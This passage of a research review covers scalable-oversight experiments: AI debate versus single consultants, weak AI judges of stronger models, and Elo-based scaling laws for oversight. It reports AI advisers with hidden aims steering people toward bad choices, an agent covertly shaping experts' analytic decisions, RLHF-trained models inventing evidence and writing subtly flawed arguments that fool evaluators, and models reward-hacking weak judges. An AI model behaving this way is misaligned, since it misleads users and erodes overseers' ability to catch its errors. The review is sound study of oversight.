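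The same group then added counter-arguments and gave more carefully selected judges five minutes per judgement in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations, 72.8% with opening arguments added, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. These differences could be due to chance. People wrote all the arguments, so the result does not reflect the weaknesses of early language models. As in the fact-checking study, the evidence helped judges, but the reasoning built on it did not improve their accuracy further.

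Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could read the story. Starting from close to even odds, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). Debates revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, so the judges were not reading the whole story through quotations.

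The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, and in about half of all the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to draw out a crucial piece of evidence. An opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the team introduced consultancy months after the debates had begun, and the participants changed over that time.

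When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time versus 80%). GPT-4 quoted much less useful evidence than people did. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, since judges were right 87% of the time in those cases and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, generating 16 candidates for each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges, again without the story, were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, which is surprising because questions should steer a debate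 towards whatever the judge is unsure about.

These gains relied on a program that checked each quotation against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. The people who did well on QuALITY with Bowman and colleagues' chatbot had the same protection, because they could look up the passages themselves.

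### Persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The judge in this part of the study was GPT-4-Turbo, so the result may not apply to people. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers, so selecting persuasive arguments mostly improves the case for wrong ones.

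Part of the decline follows from the design. If a consultant convinced the judge every time, accuracy would be 50%, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. If an equally convincing model chose its own side and was right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 90%.

That doesn't make persuasive advisers harmless. In both cases h − f would be zero, so the judge's verdicts would be useless for training.

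### COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong views, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles, on subjects such as how well different masks work.

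OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite. Judges recorded an answer and their confidence, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The last two columns below show the number of sessions in which judges changed their minds in each direction. In some rows, these numbers are calculated from other published figures.

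| Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helped mainstream judges most, because its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptical judges. But the leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and did not do the same to sceptical ones.

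Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy because they kept more of their right answers in debate, where one side argues for the answer the judge already has. Debate did not correct more of their mistakes. When a consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. People who doubt official advice may also be quicker to doubt an AI adviser, although the difference between the groups in how the two methods affected them could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The people who classified heart sounds also gave up right answers when an AI contradicted them.

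The study is a weaker test of entrenched belief than its subject suggests. The two groups were almost equally accurate before any argument, so their general attitudes to COVID-19 had little effect on how they judged the claims. Judges' confidence in a specific answer is a better guide to how firmly they held it. Among judges who were wrong and less than 40% confident, 61.5% changed to the right answer after a debate. Among those who were wrong and at least 70% confident, only a third did. Consultancy corrected slightly more of this confident group (41.9%), but the difference was not significant.

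Judges' confidence ratings were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score and only slightly worse than the debate score.

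Debate's ten-point lead also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. In the published counts, judges sided with right consultants in 84% of sessions and with wrong ones in 63%. If judges kept to those rates with a consultant who was right 70% of the time, they would score 70%, the same as with debate. They would also score 70% by accepting every answer from that consultant. Debate's lead would therefore disappear if GPT-4o, given the sources and free to choose its side, judged 70% of claims correctly.

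### People who started out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose topics on which many people would hold a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as images of black holes and the 3D printing of human organs. Each of the 507 human participants judged only one claim, so nobody could learn from one session to the next.

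Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that scientists have captured an image of a black hole or that doing so is impossible. This sorted them by whether their general belief was right. They then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations.

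Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 changing from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did with debate.

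The 16-point gain probably overstates how much a debate helps. The group started below chance, and its final score, 53 right out of 92, is close enough to half that guessing could have produced it. Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is the better estimate, and it is unlikely to be due to chance, since 58 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 switched from right to wrong.

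Combining the groups also gives a clearer picture of who benefited.

| General belief | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 181 | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| Wrong | 143 | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

People with a wrong general belief gained about 16 points and the others about 6, because those with a wrong belief started with more wrong answers and debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group. People with a wrong belief also gave up a larger share of their right answers, so their larger gain doesn't mean that they judged the debates better. Novices, who also start with more wrong answers, can likewise gain more than experts from a good assistant even if they are no better at judging it.

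The debate left most mistaken answers uncorrected, and people with a wrong general belief still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one, even though the AI arguing for the truth was as capable as its opponent. Carro and colleagues also found that people who were less sure beforehand gained about four points more than surer people, though this difference could be due to chance. In both this study and the COVID-19 study, unsure people seem to have been easier to help.

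Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit of reading the debate carried over to the second statement, because this score is almost the same as in the main condition. But with so few people, the result is equally compatible with no benefit.

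Combining judges' verdicts helped. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. A developer would do better to collect verdicts separately and count them than to have judges discuss the debate.

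Weaker AI models mostly did not benefit from the same debates, but they had less room to improve. On average, they were right about 80% of the time before reading any argument, well above people's accuracy after a debate.

### Whether debate beats taking the model's word

| Study | Judges before or without help | After consultancy | After debate | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% | Not applicable |
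| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 92.5% with the story |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | Not compared |
| Carro and colleagues, main groups | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% | About 80% for weaker models |

The last column shows an alternative that the usual comparison leaves out. An AI judge that could read the story did better than Khan and colleagues' human judges did after a debate, so the human judges would probably have scored higher by accepting the answer of a model that had read it. People were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, but they were that confident on only 65% of the questions, and the model was probably more accurate on those questions too.

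Carro and colleagues chose not to report how often Claude Opus 4.5 was right on its own, arguing that a debater also needs to be persuasive and to defend positions it knows to be false. That is fair, but a developer deciding whether to hold a debate needs to know how often the model is right without one. If weaker models scored about 80%, people would almost certainly have done better by trusting Opus's own answers than by judging its debates.

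Debate also helped people judge questions about COVID-19 and science, so the benefit does not depend on a hidden document. But in every experiment where debate helped, the debaters knew facts that the judges did not. The arguments did not help judges who could search the story themselves, as in both experiments by Parrish and colleagues. No study here tested judges who had all the relevant facts but couldn't follow the reasoning, as might happen with a long proof or a complicated program. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information, whereas future models may also reason better than their judges.

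Skill at judging also matters. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. The judges had practice in argument, many as competitive debaters, and they learned the right answer after every session. Crowd workers who see one debate and get no feedback are very different from these judges, which may explain part of the gap between 84% and 58%.

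Losing to deference on accuracy need not make debate useless for oversight, because a judge who defers catches no errors. Suppose judges don't know which side the model favours, and pick the right side in a share d of debates. If the model's own mistakes are no harder to judge than other questions, they accept d of its right answers and reject d of its wrong ones, so

h − f = d − (1 − d) = 2d − 1

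For the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, this is 0.76 with debate and 0.56 with consultancy. For the COVID-19 judges, it is 0.40 with debate and about 0.21 with consultancy. Deferring to the model scores zero. On this measure, debate gives a developer a much better training signal than a single adviser does, even where trusting the model would produce more right answers.

The conclusion then depends on whether a model's own mistakes are no harder to judge than the wrong answers used in these experiments. The researchers took those answers from a reading test or wrote them for the purpose, and the debater defending the right answer could often recognize it as right. If the model itself is mistaken, the copy assigned the right answer has to argue against the answer the model would give, and may lack the fact that would settle the question. In Khan and colleagues' debates, weak arguments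 from the debater with the right answer were the most common cause of the judges' mistakes, even though that debater had the whole story.

Studies of whether opposing arguments help people catch models' own mistakes have had mixed results, and the two sides didn't reply to each other. Reading a case for each answer helped Recchia and colleagues' participants with the questions the chatbot got wrong. Jain and colleagues found that two opposing fact-checks made no clear difference to raters when the AI's verdict was wrong. Open debate, as Kenton and colleagues call it, could provide a proper test. In this format, the model picks the answer it prefers and its opponent has to defend the other one. Researchers could run it with human judges on questions with known answers, and count how often people sided against the model when it was wrong and when it was right.

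## Advisers that push one side, and models trained to win approval

An evaluator might unknowingly face an AI that favours an answer for reasons unrelated to its merits. Someone may have instructed the AI to favour that answer, or training may have rewarded it for saying what people approve of. In a debate, by contrast, judges know that each side will defend its answer whether or not it is true, and most of the other assistants discussed so far gave bad advice by accident.

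### An agent whose preferences came from a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people who work with AI agents usually assume that they still make the important decisions while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, the paper behind that post, with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. The participants spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code for a fictional farming cooperative, whose board wanted to know whether to extend or close its advisory service for members. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth keeping, but the board had not defined productivity.

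The participants therefore had to make several choices with no single right answer. Turner (2026) describes the two defensible options for each in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Change over time, compared with other farms | Current levels, with statistical adjustment |
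| Farms covered | Those using the service | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | By how much it produces |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

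On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the agent caused this difference. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect this large hardly depends on the details of the plan.

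KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent made the case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. It did not need to deceive anyone. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

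Participants who had already taken a side often gave it up, as people did with the heart sounds. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

### Why harmless choices can add up

Following the agent was reasonable enough, since both options were defensible and someone with no strong view loses little by taking the one that comes with a good argument. The danger is that an AI could push several such choices in the same direction.

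The coin flips in the trial were independent, so the agent's preferences often pulled the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose instead that an agent favoured whichever option made the service look better on all four decisions, and that people followed it 86% of the time on each, independently. The chance that an analysis would use all four favourable options would be 0.86⁴, or about 55%, compared with about 6% if people chose at random. Each choice would still look sound to a reviewer, and the agent would have made no false statements.

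The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With one recommendation from each of 50 people, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly nothing to 35 points. The agent also made people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

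But the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory. The preferences were predictive because each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. An evaluator who checks only that a conclusion follows from the analysis would therefore miss most of this influence.

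The influence also doesn't depend on hidden instructions. An agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that use the same model could therefore agree because they all took the same advice. That would weaken majority voting, which helped a lot in the DeepMind fact-checking study.

### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they explained those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences. People who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

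Someone reading the participants' answers could not have told how much of the analysis the agent had decided, so an expert's signature, which usually counts as evidence of independent judgement, was poor evidence of it here. Commentators went too far when they took the answers as proof that experts do not notice AI's influence. A person who accepts a good argument will naturally give it as their reason, and may see no need to say where it came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

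Experts can also be less likely than beginners to admit that something influenced them. An article in The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

### Whether experience reduced the effect

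The coding agent's effect on people did not reliably shrink with research experience, self-rated expertise, education or lower trust in AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

This does not show that experience makes no difference. All the participants had passed a test of causal inference, so the trial compared experts with somewhat less experienced experts, not with novices. Just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. When nearly everyone follows the agent, there is also little variation for experience to explain. The participants knew the method but were new to farming. An agricultural economist might have had firm views on how to measure productivity and been less ready to give them up.

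The result is compatible with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners. Experience can help someone recognise a wrong answer, but in this trial neither option was wrong. The trial suggests that hiring better-qualified evaluators will not by itself stop an AI from swaying their judgement calls.

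### Fewer flaws with the agent than without it

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. About six of the 11 (55%) produced analyses with serious flaws in the method or code, compared with about three of the 50 who used the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the agent may not be the only cause. The coin flips randomised what the agent favoured, but not who had an agent. These 11 people had chosen to work without AI, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so they may have been less skilled, less careful or less used to this kind of programming than the others.

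If the agent did cause much of the improvement, it raised the quality of the work that has right answers and also determined most of the choices that are matters of judgement. An agent can then improve people's work and reduce their independent judgement at the same time. An outside reviewer looking for mistakes would have trouble separating the two effects, because they would find fewer mistakes in the analyses that the agent had steered. KIberblick makes the same point about software reviews, where a choice of database or library can reflect the agent's preference without being an error.

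### What follows for catching errors

Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that over-reliance has a definite meaning only where right answers exist. The decisions in their trial had no right answers, so the trial measures how far an AI can move a decision but not how often people catch its errors.

It is still possible to work out what the same behaviour would mean if one of the two options had been wrong. The coin would have made the agent favour the right option half the time and the wrong one half the time. With h and f again as the acceptance rates,

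share of decisions that follow the agent = ½·h + ½·f = 0.86

so h + f = 1.72. Even if people had accepted every right option, they would have accepted 72% of the wrong ones and caught 28%. If they could not tell right from wrong at all, they would have caught 14%.

These figures are limits on a hypothetical case. People might reject a plainly wrong option more often than a defensible one, and the agent had instructions to give way when the data contradicted it. A follow-up could include one decision where the agent's option is subtly but definitely wrong, and compare how often people choose it with and without the agent.

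### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues also tested AI advice on decisions that have a best answer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes their study, which PNAS published on 14 September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. The 233 participants rated four options for everyday decisions before and after at least ten exchanges with an AI adviser. Some decisions were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others were emotional, such as how to respond to criticism at work or a fight with a close friend.

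The researchers had designed one option in each set to be the best and the other three to be worse in recognisable ways. For example, one product locked the buyer into a subscription. Some participants had a neutral adviser, and others had one of two advisers with a hidden aim. The researchers told these two advisers that they would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one.

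The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of people preferring the bad option by roughly five to eight. A fivefold increase would take someone from a 20% chance to about 56%. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Most people still called these advisers helpful.

| Decisions | Neutral adviser called helpful | Advisers with a hidden aim called helpful |
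|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

Users were satisfied more often with the neutral adviser, at about 92% compared with 82% for the others. These figures combine the reported percentages on the assumption that each group had about 40 people, which the percentages fit. A developer comparing the advisers side by side would have preferred the neutral one, although one of the biased advisers scored almost the same for emotional decisions. But if the developer had seen only a biased adviser's ratings, four in five users would have appeared satisfied, and there would have been little reason to investigate.

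Some participants remarked, unprompted, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money. The advisers had a profile of each participant's personality, but a commercial chatbot with a long memory of its user could have one too. The participants were ordinary users looking for advice, not evaluators looking for faults, so the experiment is better evidence about user ratings as a source of training data than about trained reviewers.

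### When training rewards approval

In both of these experiments, researchers gave the AI its bias. The 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues is important because nobody told the models to mislead people. The researchers used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes per item to judge outputs from before and after the training.

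The models hardly improved at either task, but the share of their mistakes that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for answers about texts and 18 for programs. The trained models defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing supporting evidence and by giving consistent arguments with subtle flaws. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

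The training would have looked like progress to a developer who relied on these judgements. Suppose half of a model's answers are right both before and after training, and evaluators accept 80% of the right ones each time. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 41% to 65%, as it did with one of the rewards, overall approval rises from about 60% to 73%, although the model's accuracy has not changed.

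The judgements also become less useful for further training because h − f shrinks. It was at most 0.59 before training and at most 0.35 after it, even assuming that evaluators accepted every right answer.

These numbers may not apply directly to current systems, because the models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the evaluators had little time and no AI assistant. More time would probably have exposed many of the errors, and developers can pay for longer reviews. They can also run much better tests on programs than people write in ten minutes.

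The mechanism doesn't depend on the time limit, though. Training favours errors that evaluators miss, whether because they are rushed or because they don't know the subject well enough. More time solves the problem of rushing but does much less for the lack of knowledge, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to address. GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 is a milder case from a deployed product, where users rewarded the wrong behaviour even without a time limit.

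### Using a separate assistant

A developer could give evaluators a separate assistant that it has reason to trust, so that they need not take advice from the model under evaluation. This assistant could point out the other option or the invented evidence. These three experiments provide no direct evidence against this approach, because the analysts and the advice-seekers could consult only the biased AI, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues' evaluators had no AI help.

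A second copy of the same model would not be separate enough. If an agent with no instructions makes the same five choices in 91% of runs, another copy will usually endorse them. OpenAI has a similar concern about its code reviewer, which is built on the same underlying model as the agent whose code it checks. A model from another company might have different preferences, but it might also share some, since developers train on much of the same text and reward many of the same things.

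The developer also needs evidence that the assistant can be trusted. Tests with known answers are better evidence than people's satisfaction, which is unreliable because most people were satisfied with the advisers that misled them. Researchers can plant errors, as McAleese and colleagues did for CriticGPT, and count how many the assistant reports. But planted errors may differ from those that training produces. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a method that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour from models' internal activity. It did not work on the misleading answers that their own training had produced.

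A model that is easier to trust may also be less able to help. A developer might choose an older, weaker model because it is probably not capable of elaborate deception, but that model may be unable to follow the work it has to check. A model strong enough to follow the work would itself need supervision, and if the developer trained it using human approval, it could have learned to mislead in the same way.

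Even an honest and able assistant could become less effective once training rewards outputs it doesn't flag. Suppose it catches 90% of one kind of error and 10% of another. Training would mostly remove the first kind, because those errors lose reward, so the assistant would catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that the assistant usually catches | 80% | 20% |
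| Share of errors that it usually misses | 20% | 80% |
| Errors caught overall | 74% | 26% |

The assistant is as good as it was, and the model may make fewer errors, but three-quarters of the remaining errors now go uncaught. To notice this, a developer would have to keep measuring the share of errors caught on new outputs whose errors it can identify in some other way. The developer could also keep one assistant out of training and use it only for testing, so that the model never learns to produce errors that assistant misses.

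Finally, the evaluator has to respond sensibly when the two AI systems disagree. A trustworthy assistant might make the best case for each option, or ask for the evaluator's view before giving its own, as Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest for agents. The evidence for both is mixed. People who saw two opposing fact-checks did no better than people with no help, and giving their own answer first did not help people with the heart sounds. Arguments that exploit cognitive biases can shift the verdict in a debate, so an honest assistant may lose to a more persuasive model.

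The developer could tell evaluators to believe the assistant over the other AI, and they would probably then side with the assistant more often. But evaluators who always believed it would catch only the errors it catches. To improve on its verdicts, they would have to disagree with it when it is wrong, without a third adviser to help them recognize those cases.

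## Weaker AI judges in place of people, and a growing capability gap

Scalable oversight has to keep working as models improve, but an experiment with people can test only the models available at the time. Researchers who want to study a wider capability gap can't change how able their human judges are, but they can vary the gap by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones. In these experiments, a critic greatly improved some weak judges, but mainly where the critic was better at judging than they were, and those judges did little more than adopt its verdicts.

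AI judges are also cheap. Recchia and colleagues paid people $17.50 per question in their main experiment. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran and judged debates about programming problems for about six cents each, not counting the cost of the answer under debate. An AI judge can also evaluate the same answer repeatedly with no memory of earlier evaluations, so researchers can compare its verdicts with and without help. They can also replace the judge with a stronger one while keeping every argument the same.

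### Where direct answering did as well

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, extended tests of debate beyond stories to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. When only the debaters could see a source article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except when Gemma 7B was the judge. But judges did even better when they could read the article themselves.

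On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, judges did about as well answering directly as they did with debate. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. The researchers suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters.

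They also read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but this helps only if the judge can follow the explanation.

The study also tested judges on the model's own mistakes, which the main human debate experiments did not do. When a single adviser argued for the answer it preferred, judges were as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, so h − f was about zero. When an opponent argued against that answer, judges rejected many more wrong answers but also slightly more right ones. Overall accuracy did not improve, because the model was right on 71–88% of the questions, depending on the type. Debate therefore improved the training signal without improving accuracy, as the human results had suggested it might.

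### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and each then argued its case twice. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. In another condition, the judge saw only the solution.

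The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which does not reward deference as accuracy does. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge can call a solution "right" or "wrong". For each verdict, precision is the share of the solutions given that verdict that deserve it, and recall is the share of the solutions deserving it that receive it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.43, because its F1 for "wrong" is zero.

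The last two columns below give the gain in macro-F1, in hundredths.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Debate over consultancy | Critic's first verdict over solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
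| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |

Debate helped three of the five judges a lot and did not help the other two. The later arguments did not measurably improve on the critic's first verdict. On the code problems, that verdict cost about a third as much as a full debate.

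The published error rates also imply roughly how many wrong solutions each judge caught.

| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35% | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 51% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 30% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Qwen3.5-35B gained the most, catching nearly twice as many errors with debate as with the solution alone. For Opus 4.5, comparing debate with consultancy is misleading, because hearing the proposer's defence halved the rate at which it caught errors, and debate only partly restored that rate. Debate still made Opus a better judge overall, because it accepted 99% of correct solutions instead of 65%.

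Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held for the last two judges. The gpt-oss critic caught only about 47% of wrong solutions, fewer than its judge caught alone. That judge also checked less on its own once it had a critic. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge invented a special case for zero that was not in the code and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

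This explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairs of models, and in every pair either both conditions held or neither did. An AI reviewer also decided which verdicts involved real checking, and nobody compared its decisions with a person's.

Even without a critic, all five judges were more accurate than they would have been by accepting every solution. The human debate experiments never showed this. Beating that baseline was probably easier here because a judge can test a program on an example without being able to write the program. But the three judges that debate helped were about as accurate as their critics.

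| | Accepting every solution | Critic alone | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% | 78% | 81% |

The critic helped the judge a lot, but the two together did little or no better than the critic alone, as with people who used CriticGPT. A developer who trusted the critic could use its verdicts directly. The experiment did not test how the judge responds to a misleading critic, which a developer would need to know if they didn't trust the critic.

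The size of the gain also depends on how badly the judge does alone. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge and kept the same arguments, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the score with debate hardly changed. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the lead in the same way, to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate.

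In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, which used a different set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and later found problems in 57% of the tasks. These flaws could well be the cause, but many real tasks are ambiguous too.

Better verdicts do not guarantee better training, and Elasky and colleagues did not attempt any training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics using rewards from a weaker AI judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors when there was no critic. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate throughout training and raised the model's peak accuracy. The researchers warn that, without limits on the players in the debate,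 the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

### Success as a function of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight would fare at gaps nobody has tested. They borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. For a judge facing a pair of debaters,

chance that the judge picks the right side = 1 / (1 + 10^((debaters' rating − judge's rating)/400))

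Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead for the judge gives 91%.

The researchers had models judge one another's debates and used the results to rate each model as a judge and as a debater. They then fitted lines relating both ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With these lines, they could estimate the chance of success for a judge and debaters of any general ability.

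More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions. Their ratings as debaters stayed roughly flat, probably because a more capable model argues better for both sides. Kenton and colleagues had found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate.

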